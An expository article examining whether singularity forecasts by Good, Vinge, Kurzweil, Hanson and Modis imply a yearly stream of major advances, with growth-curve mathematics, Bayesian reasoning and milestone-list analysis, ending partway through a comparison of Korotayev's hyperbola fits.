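# Why the yearly major technological advances implied by singularity forecasts have not obviously arrived

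## The singularity idea and the objection from missing advances

A technological singularity is a predicted period in which technology changes so fast that nobody living before it can foresee life afterwards. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value grows without limit, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. The best-known forecasts place a technological singularity in the first half of the twenty-first century. A common objection is that if it were so close, inventions as important as electricity or antibiotics should already be arriving every year or so, and many observers see nothing of the kind.

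### What Good, Vinge and Kurzweil meant

The British mathematician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism behind most versions of the idea. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He had already sketched this in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), where he expected people to hand every problem of science and technology over to such machines. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century.

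The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its popular name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computers, from large networks that "wake up", from close links between people and machines, or from biology, and he compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. If the singularity failed to happen, he expected that hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work, and that the world would have very powerful computers but no runaway growth in intelligence.

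The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) tied the singularity to a general law of progress in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He argued that each stage of technology provides better tools for building the next, and that successful technologies attract more resources, so progress leads to faster progress. When one method, such as shrinking transistors, reaches its limits, another replaces it. In this account, the singularity is change so fast and deep that it ruptures human history. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described it as a period that irreversibly transforms human life, in which people merge with their technology, and estimated that the pace of progress doubles every decade. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as expecting AI that can do everything a human can by 2029 and the singularity by 2045.

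Kurzweil describes a steady acceleration, in which the overall pace of technology has long been rising smoothly and continues to rise. Good describes an intelligence explosion, in which very rapid progress begins once machines cross a threshold. The word "singularity" is used for both ideas, and for others. *The Singularity is Nonsense* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom on three things it can refer to: extremely fast technological development, the creation of superhuman AI, and a point beyond which prediction fails. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, found that careful accounts of a singularity by mid-century combine acceleration, a break in human history and superintelligence. The objection from missing advances applies to the claim of acceleration.

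### Four kinds of growth

How much change a forecast implies for the present depends on the growth curve it assumes. Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so the doubling time stays constant. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post by the computer scientist Ed Felten on CITP's technology-policy blog at Princeton, gives two examples. A bank account growing at 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and an economy growing at 3% doubles in about 23. Under hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. An S-curve, or logistic curve, looks exponential at first, grows fastest at its midpoint and then levels off at a ceiling.

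In the table, all four quantities start at 1. The linear one gains 1 per decade, and the exponential one doubles every decade. The hyperbolic one follows 80/(80 − t), where t is years elapsed. The S-curve has a ceiling of 100 and almost doubles each decade at first.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 40 | 5 | 16 | 2 | 13.9 |
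| 60 | 7 | 64 | 4 | 39.3 |
| 70 | 8 | 128 | 8 | 56.4 |
| 80 | 9 | 256 | infinite | 72.1 |

The hyperbola is the slowest of the four for most of its run. Its first doubling takes 40 years, and the next three take 20, 10, and 5. It overtakes the exponential only about four months before year 80.

Only the hyperbola among these curves has a singularity in the mathematical sense. Felten doubts that this matters much, since virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment under CITP's post, arguing that the population's annual growth rate once rose from 0.001% to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%, which means the population grew faster than exponentially. Such growth may not last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) describes a well-known 1960 model in which continued hyperbolic growth made the world population infinite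 by 2026. He instead cites a projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. He also describes a hyperbolic model by Bostrom in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

Kurzweil wrote that growth rates in his singularity would stay finite, though steep enough to look vertical to unenhanced humans. Thorstad points out that whether exponential growth counts as acceleration depends on the measure. The percentage gained each year is constant, but the absolute amount gained keeps rising. A count of major advances per year is an absolute amount, so if each advance represents roughly the same amount of progress, exponential growth is enough to make the count rise.

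#### Why an exponential has no take-off point

Kurzweil also wrote in 2005 that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and after which it soon turns explosive. Mathematically there is no such place. The exponential in the table is 2^(t/10). Looking at it from s years later gives

2^((t+s)/10) = 2^(s/10) × 2^(t/10),

which is the original curve multiplied by a constant. An observer at year 70 who rescales the vertical axis therefore sees exactly what an observer at year 0 sees. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the curve is a straight line with no bend anywhere. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis made this point against Kurzweil: as Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, noted, the apparent knee slides forwards or backwards in time when someone changes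 the vertical scale of the chart.

In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), the writer Kevin Kelly argued that a singularity consisting only of a steep-looking exponential is an illusion that moves with the observer. He reproduced drawings by Philip Winston in which a curve appears to go vertical 30 years in the future. When the same curve is extended by another ten years, the stretch that looked vertical looks flat, and the curve appears to go vertical further on.

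Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, granted that an exponential looks the same everywhere but argued that its effects differ. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, which looks identical on a logarithmic chart, and the consequences were far larger. An exponential can therefore start to matter at a particular moment, but that moment depends on something outside the curve, in this case the number of people a network could reach. The growth rate alone is not enough to work out when that moment comes for technology as a whole.

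#### Why an S-curve looks exponential early on

The logistic formula, as Modis gives it, is

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))),

where M is the ceiling, t₀ the time of the midpoint and α the steepness. It describes growth whose speed is proportional both to how much has already happened and to how much remains. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is enormous and the 1 beside it makes almost no difference. Drop the 1 and what remains is M × e^(α(t − t₀)), ordinary exponential growth.

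The two curves separate slowly. When the S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential exceeds it by p/(1 − p), which is 11% at a tenth of the ceiling, 15% at 13% of the ceiling, and 100% at the midpoint. Modis took a 15% gap as the point where nobody could still confuse the two, and by then the S-curve can grow only about sevenfold more. In the table, the gap reaches 15% around year 40 (16 against 13.9). With noisy historical data, it probably takes longer to tell the curves apart.

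Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves but argues that new ones keep replacing old ones, so the combined trend stays exponential. Modis answers that this succession follows a larger S-curve, which also has a ceiling. Past acceleration alone is not enough to determine which of them is right.

### What would count as an advance

In this objection, a major advance is a technology that changes how most people live or work. This test is loose enough that reasonable people could disagree about whether the smartphone counts separately from the internet, and such decisions change the number of recent advances.

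Economists have a narrower category, the general-purpose technology, which many industries adopt and build on. Electricity and computing are examples. Their usual proxy for technological progress, which doesn't require counting inventions, is total factor productivity, the output that the amount of labour and capital in use does not explain. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, and capital earns a third of national income and labour the rest. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth (a third of 3) and labour for about 0.7 (two thirds of 1). The remaining 1.3 points or so are growth in total factor productivity. This remainder also includes the effects of anything else the calculation leaves out, such as better management or errors in the data.

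### The objection as an argument

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, made this objection by comparing his own life since 1956 with that of his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the introduction of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent during her lifetime. He had mainly seen the information age and the contraceptive pill. He wrote that little had come of the moon landings, and that biotechnology and nanotechnology had not yet affected his life. He concluded that he had seen less technological progress than his parents, let alone his grandparents.

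Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. If a singularity is due within decades, major advances should already be arriving at a rising rate, about one a year by now.
2. They are not.
3. If they were, people would notice.
4. So the singularity is distant or will not happen.

The figure of one a year reflects forecasts that extend lists of historical milestones, whose predicted events Modis was already calling overdue in 2012.

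People who raise this objection do not see a stream of major advances. They assume they would notice one, so they conclude that none exists. If a coming singularity requires such a stream, its absence rules out a singularity within decades. Someone could accept this whole argument and still expect a singularity in 2150.

A version in terms of probability is less brittle. By Bayes' rule, failing to see the stream multiplies the odds of a near singularity by

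P(no visible stream | singularity near) / P(no visible stream | singularity not near).

If the chance of seeing no obvious major advances by now were 10% under a singularity forecast and 80% under the alternative, their absence would cut the forecast's odds by a factor of eight. Their absence would not count against a forecast in which everything looks ordinary until just before the singularity.

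Rejecting the claim that advances should already be speeding up requires such a theory. An intelligence explosion is the obvious candidate, since on Good's account it can't begin until an ultraintelligent machine exists, and Vinge thought the event that set it off might surprise even the researchers involved. Hyperbolic growth could also work if the present is early enough on the curve. Someone who believes in steady acceleration would need a different reply, for instance that the pace of technology can keep doubling without producing a major advance every year.

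Anyone who denies that the advances are missing needs either a list of them or a measurement that shows them. One reader who commented under Nordmann's article at first shared his impression, but changed their mind after listing what had changed lives since about 1957, including cash machines, container shipping, pacemakers, satellite navigation and magnetic resonance imaging. Such a list would refute the premise only if its entries met a stated test for a major advance and came faster in recent decades than in earlier ones.

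The objection assumes that people would notice major advances, which is wrong if fast change feels normal to those living through it. Kurzweil argued that a short stretch of an exponential looks like a straight line, so people adapt to the current pace and assume it is permanent. Kelly, who thinks the singularity is an illusion, went further and argued that people can recognise a shift to a new level of organisation only in retrospect, not while they are inside it. In a separate essay, he imagined people deciding long afterwards that the singularity had already happened, with benefits that nobody had predicted and that took a long time to appreciate. An economist could reach a similar conclusion by showing that statistics omit new technology or record it late.

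As of December 2026, AI is producing rapid advances in some fields while economic statistics show little visible change, so a quick look around no longer settles the matter as Nordmann thought it did in 2008. Vinge's window has four years left, and Kurzweil's date is nineteen years away. Saying that the advances have not "obviously" arrived is a claim about what onlookers and statisticians can see so far, not about the technology itself. It would be true whether the advances were absent, too recent to show, or too badly measured to show.

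## Which singularity theories predict a steady stream of advances

The objection assumes that if a singularity is due within decades, major advances should already be arriving at a rising rate. Nordmann took this for granted because he described the singularity as the logical conclusion of exponential technological growth. That description fits Kurzweil's theory but not Good's, in which an intelligence explosion in 2040 would imply nothing in particular about inventions in 2026.

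In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three schools of thought about the singularity, each with a core claim and a bolder "strong" claim. He found it annoying when people conflated the three.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so change is faster than it was centuries ago | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
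| Event Horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future far stranger than new gadgets could | Nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do, so the future beyond that point is unknowable |
| Intelligence Explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds will design still smarter minds | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement, so intelligence surges until it meets physical limits |

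Accelerating Change is another name for steady acceleration. Yudkowsky thought the theories' core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. For example, extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that the world afterward is predictable and that smarter minds won't speed up the trend.

Only the strong claim of Accelerating Change predicts a steady stream of major advances. Its core claim compares the present with the world 500 and 5,000 years ago, so it could be true even if technology had slowed since 1970. The other two schools make claims about what happens once superhuman intelligence exists, and neither gives a rate of invention before then.

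### Kurzweil's sums

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that the "paradigm shift rate", meaning the overall rate of technical progress, was doubling about every decade. A paradigm shift is a fundamental change of method, such as the move from vacuum tubes to transistors. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate, and that the first 100 years' worth would take 25 calendar years. He estimated that the whole twentieth century had brought about 25 years of progress at that same rate, because progress had been slower for most of the century.

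The 2005 book, in a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Ray Kurzweil's*, counts the twentieth century's progress as 20 years' worth instead. Kurzweil predicted another 20 years' worth by 2014, and the same again in the next seven years. *Reinventing humanity* (Kurzweil, 2006) repeats these figures. *celebrating* (Kurzweil, 2020), a selection of his essays for the book's fifteenth anniversary, still gives the 20,000-year figure.

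The sums are easy to rework. Let the pace be 1 in 2000 and let t be the number of years since then, so that the pace is 2^(t/10). In 2026 it is 2^2.6, about six times the pace of 2000. The progress that accumulates over the first T years, measured in years at the 2000 rate, is

∫₀ᵀ 2^(t/10) dt = (10 / ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1) ≈ 14.4 × (2^(T/10) − 1).

| Quantity | Kurzweil's figure | Smooth doubling every ten years |
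|---|---|---|
| Progress in the twenty-first century | about 20,000 years | about 14,760 years |
| Calendar time for the first 100 years of progress | 25 years | 30 years |
| Progress in the twentieth century | 25 years (2001), 20 years (2005) | 14.4 years |
| First further 20 years of progress complete | 2014 | 2012 |
| Second further 20 years of progress complete | about 2021 | 2019 |

Kurzweil probably reached 20,000 by counting every decade at the pace it reaches at its end, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. The same method gives exactly his 25 calendar years. His total is about a third too high, but the error hardly matters because a doubling time of nine and a half years instead of ten would give roughly the same total.

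The 20,000-year figure is of little use for judging the theory today because half of the progress falls in the 2090s, and only about 310 years of it, or 2%, comes before 2045, when Kurzweil expects the singularity. The claims about 2014 and 2021 are better tests because both dates have passed. On the smooth curve, the world made about 73 years of progress between 2000 and 2026, more than three and a half times what the 2005 book assigns to the whole twentieth century.

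His figures also imply that the world advanced about as much between 2000 and 2003 as it did between 1900 and 1950, the half-century that brought aeroplanes, mass-produced cars and antibiotics. For the twentieth century to equal 25 years of progress at the 2000 rate, the pace must have doubled about every 18 years on average, which makes the first half of the century worth only about three years at the 2000 rate. The comparison is very hard to believe if progress means change in how people live. It is easier to believe if progress means something like computing power, but then the theory no longer implies advances of the kind Nordmann was looking for.

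Kurzweil has a reason to expect some effects to arrive late. He compares computing to the legend in which an emperor owes one grain of rice for the first square of a chessboard, two for the second, four for the third and so on. Halfway through, the emperor has handed over about one large field's worth, and the amounts become unmanageable only in the second half. In 2001, Kurzweil put computing at roughly the halfway point. This could explain why decades of doubling in computer power changed little at first. But it is no defense of his claims about overall progress, because he gave dates for those.

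#### From the pace of progress to advances per year

Kurzweil also wrote in 2001 that paradigm shifts now took only a few years. If he meant three to five years each, a sixfold acceleration would shorten them to six to ten months by 2026. The objection's figure of one major advance a year is, if anything, low.

He may instead mean that people adopt new technologies faster. In a second passage on organism.earth, he measures the speed of a paradigm shift by how long a technology takes to go from inception to use by a quarter of the population in advanced countries. The World Wide Web did so within a decade, which a sixfold acceleration would cut to about 20 months. Faster adoption doesn't require more inventions, so progress in this sense could accelerate steadily without a growing stream of them. But this reading would remove the basis for the 20,000-year figure, which requires each year to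 contain more progress than the last.

#### What the law of accelerating returns covers

Kurzweil's essay includes a small mathematical model of the law. It assumes that the computing power a fixed sum of money buys (V) is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers (W), and that W grows at a rate proportional to V because better computers help engineers design better ones. This gives dW/dt = kW, so both grow exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, k rises over time and growth becomes faster than exponential.

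This model covers only computing and has no terms for medicine, transport or energy. Kurzweil bases his claim about the overall pace of progress on a separate trend, the shrinking gaps between historical turning points. By his figures, computer power per dollar was doubling every year by 2001, a thousandfold gain per decade, while the overall pace doubled only once a decade. Computing could follow his curve for decades even if his claim about the overall pace were wrong.

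Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity depends mainly on hardware. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he meant to compare the total computation of machines with that of human brains, but used the hardware produced each year instead of the total in existence. He also suggested that software would develop quickly, without comparing its progress with that of hardware. These problems are separate from his claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade. A lack of steady major advances is strong evidence against that claim, but less direct evidence against the 2045 date.

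### Why an intelligence explosion needs no run-up

Good's argument starts from a machine that already surpasses people at everything, including machine design. He expected such ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines and declined to guess what principles they would use. People would not need to invent anything after the first one, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

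In 1959, Good had proposed what may be a lower threshold, with the explosion beginning once a machine is "good enough" to design an even better machine. Such a machine might be very bad at medicine or driving, so its makers could reach this threshold before AI had changed much else.

Both versions leave out a premise about returns. A machine that can design a slightly better machine doesn't set off an explosion if every round is harder than the last and yields less. Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction makes the condition explicit. Let k be the average number of further improvements that each improvement sets off. A single human contribution then leads to

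1 + k + k² + k³ + …

improvements in all. When k is below 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − k), so k = 0.5 gives a total of 2. The process dies out, and people have to start it again with another idea. When k is above 1, the sum grows without limit until something physical stops it.

While k stays well below 1, technology moves at about the speed human researchers can manage. Good's argument works equally well whether that speed is rising, steady or falling, so a lack of advances like antibiotics and aeroplanes is not evidence against a later explosion.

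In a passage quoted in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Bostrom thought it much harder to get from present technology to roughly human-level AI than from there to superintelligence, which is another reason to expect a long wait followed by rapid advances. The essay's title states the rival view that the explosion has already begun, and people who hold that view do have to explain why the advances are missing.

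### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson theorizes that long stretches of steady growth end in sudden jumps. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. For most of that time, the estimates are based on population, since people lived close to subsistence and extra output mainly supported more people. He found that three exponential "growth modes" fit the estimates well. His later IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives rounded figures for each mode.

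| Mode | Doubling time | Doublings up to 2008 | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | 9 | – |
| Farming | about 900 years | 7 | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | 10 | about 60 times |

In Hanson's theory, growth is roughly steady within each growth mode. He argues that fire, writing, computers and plastics did not change the basic growth rate of their eras, and that only the innovations behind farming and industry did. He saw little sign of acceleration in world output between 1950 and 2003. His theory doesn't predict that advances will become more frequent before the jump to the next mode.

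Another speed-up of 60 to 250 times would cut the present doubling time of 15 years to somewhere between three weeks and three months. (Hanson's article has a week to a month, which fits the shorter doubling time of 6.3 years that his preferred model assigns to industry once the transition is complete.)

A new growth mode could begin with little warning because it starts as a tiny part of the economy. A new sector that doubles every two weeks and makes up a ten-thousandth of world output would barely register in the previous quarter's statistics, yet about 27 weeks later it would be as large as everything else combined. Hanson also worked through a slower case, in which the old and new modes depend on each other as much as farming and industry did. He supposed that the effect first becomes noticeable in 2041, when growth is 6% above its usual rate, or about 5.0% instead of 4.7%. A year earlier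 the difference is below 0.4%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040.

Hanson thinks the most likely cause is machines that can do most human mental work, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. He argued that even radical nanotechnology would only lower the cost of manufacturing capital, which accounted for less than a tenth of the US economy. In his theory, machines about as capable as people would be enough, because factories could make them much faster than parents and schools can raise and train new workers. Good's theory, by contrast, requires machines that surpass people and improve themselves.

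The evidence for this is thin. Three modes provide only two transitions to learn from, and the oldest data are rough guesses about population. Hanson's dates also vary widely depending on which earlier period he compares industry with. If industry lasted for as many doublings as foraging or farming did, the next transition should have come in 1976 or 1996. If it lasted for as many as the earlier growth of animal brains, the transition would come in about 2072. When he refitted the models using only data up to 1900, one predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, but the one he prefers predicted only 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. Hanson was also less confident than the magazine article suggests. He wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that his last draft had said a great discontinuity "may" come, whereas in the published text he expects one.

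### How far the missing stream shifts the odds

Good's and Hanson's theories can share a row in a Bayesian calculation because both put the break at a threshold. Suppose someone starts with equal confidence in steady acceleration, a threshold theory and no singularity, and puts the chance of seeing no obvious stream of major advances by now at 0.1 under steady acceleration and 0.9 under each of the others. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood and dividing by the sum of these products, 0.633, gives the last column.

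| Theory | Prior | Chance of no visible stream | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady acceleration | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 5% |
| Threshold theory | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.300 | 47% |
| No singularity | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.300 | 47% |

The lack of a steady stream of advances nearly rules out steady acceleration. But the probability of a singularity of either kind falls only from 67% to 53%, because a threshold theory and no singularity remain equally likely. The objection is therefore strong against Kurzweil's version, but it gives someone who held Good's view from the start very little reason to change their mind.

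These inputs are guesses, and the 0.1 is the most debatable. Someone who thinks major advances could easily have arrived unnoticed might raise it to 0.5, which would leave steady acceleration at 22%. The table also treats the theories as exclusive, but many people believe in both a smooth acceleration and an eventual explosion. They can give up the smooth acceleration and still expect an explosion, but they would no longer have grounds for any date they derived from the smooth curve.

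### Signs before a threshold

A threshold theory is partly protected from evidence until the threshold arrives, but an ordinary-looking world also can't count in its favour. People who believe the theory therefore need some other reason, such as the argument about machine design or Hanson's growth history.

Dates offer a more direct test. Good's forecast for the twentieth century failed. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 is still open, and *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010) kept to it. Suppose someone in 1993 had put 90% on that window, spread evenly over its 26 years, and 10% on later or never. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2026, four years of the window are left. The probability remaining in the window is 0.9 × 4/26, or about 0.14, against 0.10 for later or never. On that evidence alone, their confidence in the window should have dropped from 90% to 58%.

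Some people who hold threshold theories have also named signs to look for. In 1993, Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, leaving truly productive work to a shrinking elite. He also expected radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster. Ideas that once took decades to spread already seemed to him to take only about eighteen months, though he admitted that his own imagination might be fading. In 2010 he named driverless cars and machine translation as fields to watch over the next few years, and said that any problems that proved hard to solve would also be informative.

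Vinge (2005) listed symptoms that would suggest a singularity is not coming. Hardware trends would level off, very large software projects would fail, and programs would become more bloated for less and less benefit. He also included a half-serious law, credited to Steve Edelson, that the number of possible inventions nobody makes grows exponentially.

Some of these signs are much better evidence than others. Nobody can count the inventions that people fail to make. Automation of skilled work would probably continue for some time without any singularity, so it should shift the odds only a little. Stalled hardware is much better evidence, because engineers can measure it and it is unlikely under a threshold theory that relies on faster computers. None of Vinge's signs is a new household technology on the scale of electricity, and neither is the progress in computer vision and robotics that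 led the robotics researcher behind *Singularity Indicators* to start taking a singularity seriously in 2006.

Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop will probably be the first that AI can run without people, and it has the shortest delays, because training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory. If that loop alone is strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion, the earliest sign would be faster improvement in AI software, perhaps well before most people's lives change.

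How much warning these signs would give depends on how quickly k approaches 1. At k = 0.5, each human contribution leads to 2 improvements in total. At 0.9 it leads to 10, and at 0.99 to 100, still below the threshold. A slow climb would therefore produce rapid, visible progress in AI beforehand, and probably some in the fields that use it. In his 2005 talk, Vinge allowed for both a "hard takeoff" lasting days or hours and a "soft takeoff" lasting years. Someone who expects a soft takeoff to be under way by now can't claim a 0.9 chance of seeing no stream of advances. If they put that chance at 0.6, the probability of their theory in the example above would fall to 38%, and the probability of no singularity would rise to 56%.

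## Forecasts drawn from lists of historical milestones

Kurzweil bases his claim about the overall pace of progress on the shrinking gaps between historical turning points. If the gaps keep shrinking in a regular way, anyone with the dates can calculate when the next turning points are due. Modis did this in 2002. Although he never believed the result, his calculation is the most exact source of the prediction that world-changing advances should by now arrive every year or faster.

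### From 302 events to 28 milestones

In his 2012 chapter, Modis explains that he built the dataset from fifteen timelines of major events in the history of the universe, life and humanity, including Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar and a list from the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. He plotted all 302 events in a histogram, found 28 clusters, and turned each cluster into one milestone with one date. The series starts with the Big Bang and ends in 1995 with the internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

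Modis openly acknowledges the weaknesses in his data. Only twelve of the timelines were independent, and only Sagan's covered the whole period with dates. Boyer's had no dates, so Modis supplied them. Another timeline consisted of his own guesses, and some of the material came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online.

To get from dates to a measure of change, Modis used a simple rule:

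importance = change introduced × time until the next milestone.

A milestone is more important if it changes more, or if the world then goes longer without another one. Modis assumed that events prominent enough to make the final list are all about equally important. If I is that shared importance and ΔTᵢ is the number of years between milestone i and the next, the change that milestone i introduced is

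ΔCᵢ = I / ΔTᵢ.

His published figures amount to setting I at 1, so the change is just one divided by the gap in years.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to next milestone | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel, writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 0.0004 |
| Democracy, city-states, Buddha | 2,437 | 997 | 0.0010 |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 1,440 | 901 | 0.0011 |
| Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 316 | 0.0032 |
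| Industrial Revolution | 223 | 123 | 0.0081 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 100 | 50 | 0.0200 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 0.0222 |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | unknown in 2002 | – |

These forecasts depend almost entirely on the assumption that all milestones are equally important. Nobody measured how much the steam engine or the transistor changed anything, so the "change" column adds no information to the dates. If the cluster with nuclear energy and DNA were twice as important as the Industrial Revolution, its change value would double even though the dates stayed the same. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) defends the assumption by saying that he picked the milestones because each one reshaped what followed. He also calls the method a heuristic rather than a precise measure, which seems right.

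### Two forecasts from one set of dates

Modis fitted two curves to the change values, plotting them against each milestone's number in the series instead of its calendar year. On the exponential curve, each milestone brings a fixed multiple of the previous one's change. The other curve is bell-shaped and gives the speed of growth along an S-curve, so it rises like an exponential at first, peaks at the S-curve's midpoint and then falls. A predicted amount of change can be converted back into a gap between milestones, which gives a predicted date.

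| Milestone | Exponential fit | Gap before it (years) | Logistic fit | Gap before it (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 13.7 | 2033 | 38 |
| 30 | 2015 | 6.5 | 2078 | 45 |
| 31 | 2018 | 3.1 | 2146 | 68 |
| 32 | 2020 | 1.5 | 2270 | 124 |
| 33 | 2021 | 0.7 | 2515 | 245 |

The two forecasts differ greatly, but both curves fit the historical data about equally well. They differ most clearly over the last known gap between milestones. The exponential fit implies that the milestone after nuclear energy and DNA should have come about 29 years later, but it took 45. The choice between infinite change and a slowdown lasting centuries therefore depended heavily on the length of that one gap. Modis conceded that the logistic curve's slightly better fit was a weak argument for it.

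Because the logistic curve is symmetrical and peaks in the 1990s, Modis inferred that the universe will last roughly another 15 billion years. A list made up mostly of events on one planet can't support that conclusion, which is a good reason not to take his date of 2515 very seriously either.

### Why the exponential series ends at a finite date

In the exponential forecast, the predicted change rises from 0.1540 to 0.3247, 0.6846, 1.4435 and 3.0436. Each value is about 2.1 times the one before, so each gap is shorter than the last by the same factor. Call the first gap g (13.7 years) and the factor r (2.108). The total time that all future gaps take up is

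g + g/r + g/r² + g/r³ + … = g × r/(r − 1) ≈ 13.7 × 1.90 ≈ 26 years.

The series fits an infinite number of milestones into the 26 years after 1995, so it ends in about 2021. Modis seems to have rounded slightly differently. He wrote that milestones would arrive every six days by 2022 and that infinite change would follow within a year, although his own change values imply that it would follow within a week.

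This is why growth that is exponential in milestone number is hyperbolic in calendar time. Let t* be the date at which the series ends. After n further milestones, the time left is 26/rⁿ years and the next gap is 13.7/rⁿ years, so the next gap is always about 53% of the time left. The number of milestones per year is one divided by the gap:

milestones per year ≈ 1.90 / (t* − t).

That is a hyperbola with its singularity at t*.

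On such a curve, the rate of one milestone a year lasts only briefly. The gap between milestones falls from 1.5 years to 0.7 around 2020, and to weeks a few months later. Nobody could invent, let alone adopt, something on the scale of nuclear energy every six days, so the curve had to stop matching events at some point, but it was unclear whether that would happen before or after the yearly stage.

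### Kurzweil's chart and the reply to it

Kurzweil made this kind of data famous. In his 2005 book, he plotted key events by how long ago they happened and how long the next one took to arrive, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The points fell roughly on a straight line from the origin of life to the personal computer. He then plotted all fifteen timelines together, followed by Modis's 28 milestones, and argued that the line did not depend on his choice of events.

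The blogger Kevin Drum, who agreed with most of Kurzweil's thesis, noticed that the chart of Kurzweil's own list of events stopped about thirty years before Kurzweil's book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart. He asked why the singularity was not already imminent.

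Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a line on a chart whose time axis is logarithmic. He said such a chart shows only that acceleration has happened, and that forecasters should instead plot the trend against ordinary calendar time and check whether it is exponential. He gave Kevin Kelly the same answer in 2006.

He is right about the axis. If the horizontal scale measures years before the present, a straight line must bring the gap down to zero at the present, whichever year that is. But if the chart shows only past acceleration, as his answer implies, it is no evidence about the pace of progress in 2026.

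Modis's milestones also fail the test that Kurzweil recommends. If the pace of progress doubled every decade, the gaps between milestones should have become 32 times shorter between 1900 and 1950, but they went from 50 years to 45. Between the Industrial Revolution and 1900 they should have become about 5,000 times shorter, but they went from 123 years to 50. Progress looks faster on Kurzweil's own list because it has separate entries for the computer and the personal computer, and he counts only fourteen years from the personal computer to the World Wide Web. The straight line across billions of years may well appear no matter who compiles the list, but the pace over the last century depends on the compiler, and any forecast for the 2020s has to be based on that century.

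### Panov's list and Korotayev's hyperbola

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a similar list without knowing about Modis's. His twenty "biospheric revolutions" run from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. He found that each phase was 2.67 times shorter on average than the one before, and that the series converged on 2004.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, compared the two lists. The sources did not overlap at all, and most of Panov's were Russian. Only the origin of life had more or less the same name and date on both. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis had ten milestones and Panov had seven, with little correspondence between them. Korotayev then fitted a hyperbola to each list, where y is the number of milestones per year:

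- Modis's list, without the Big Bang: y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)
- Panov's list: y ≈ 1.886 / (2027 − t)

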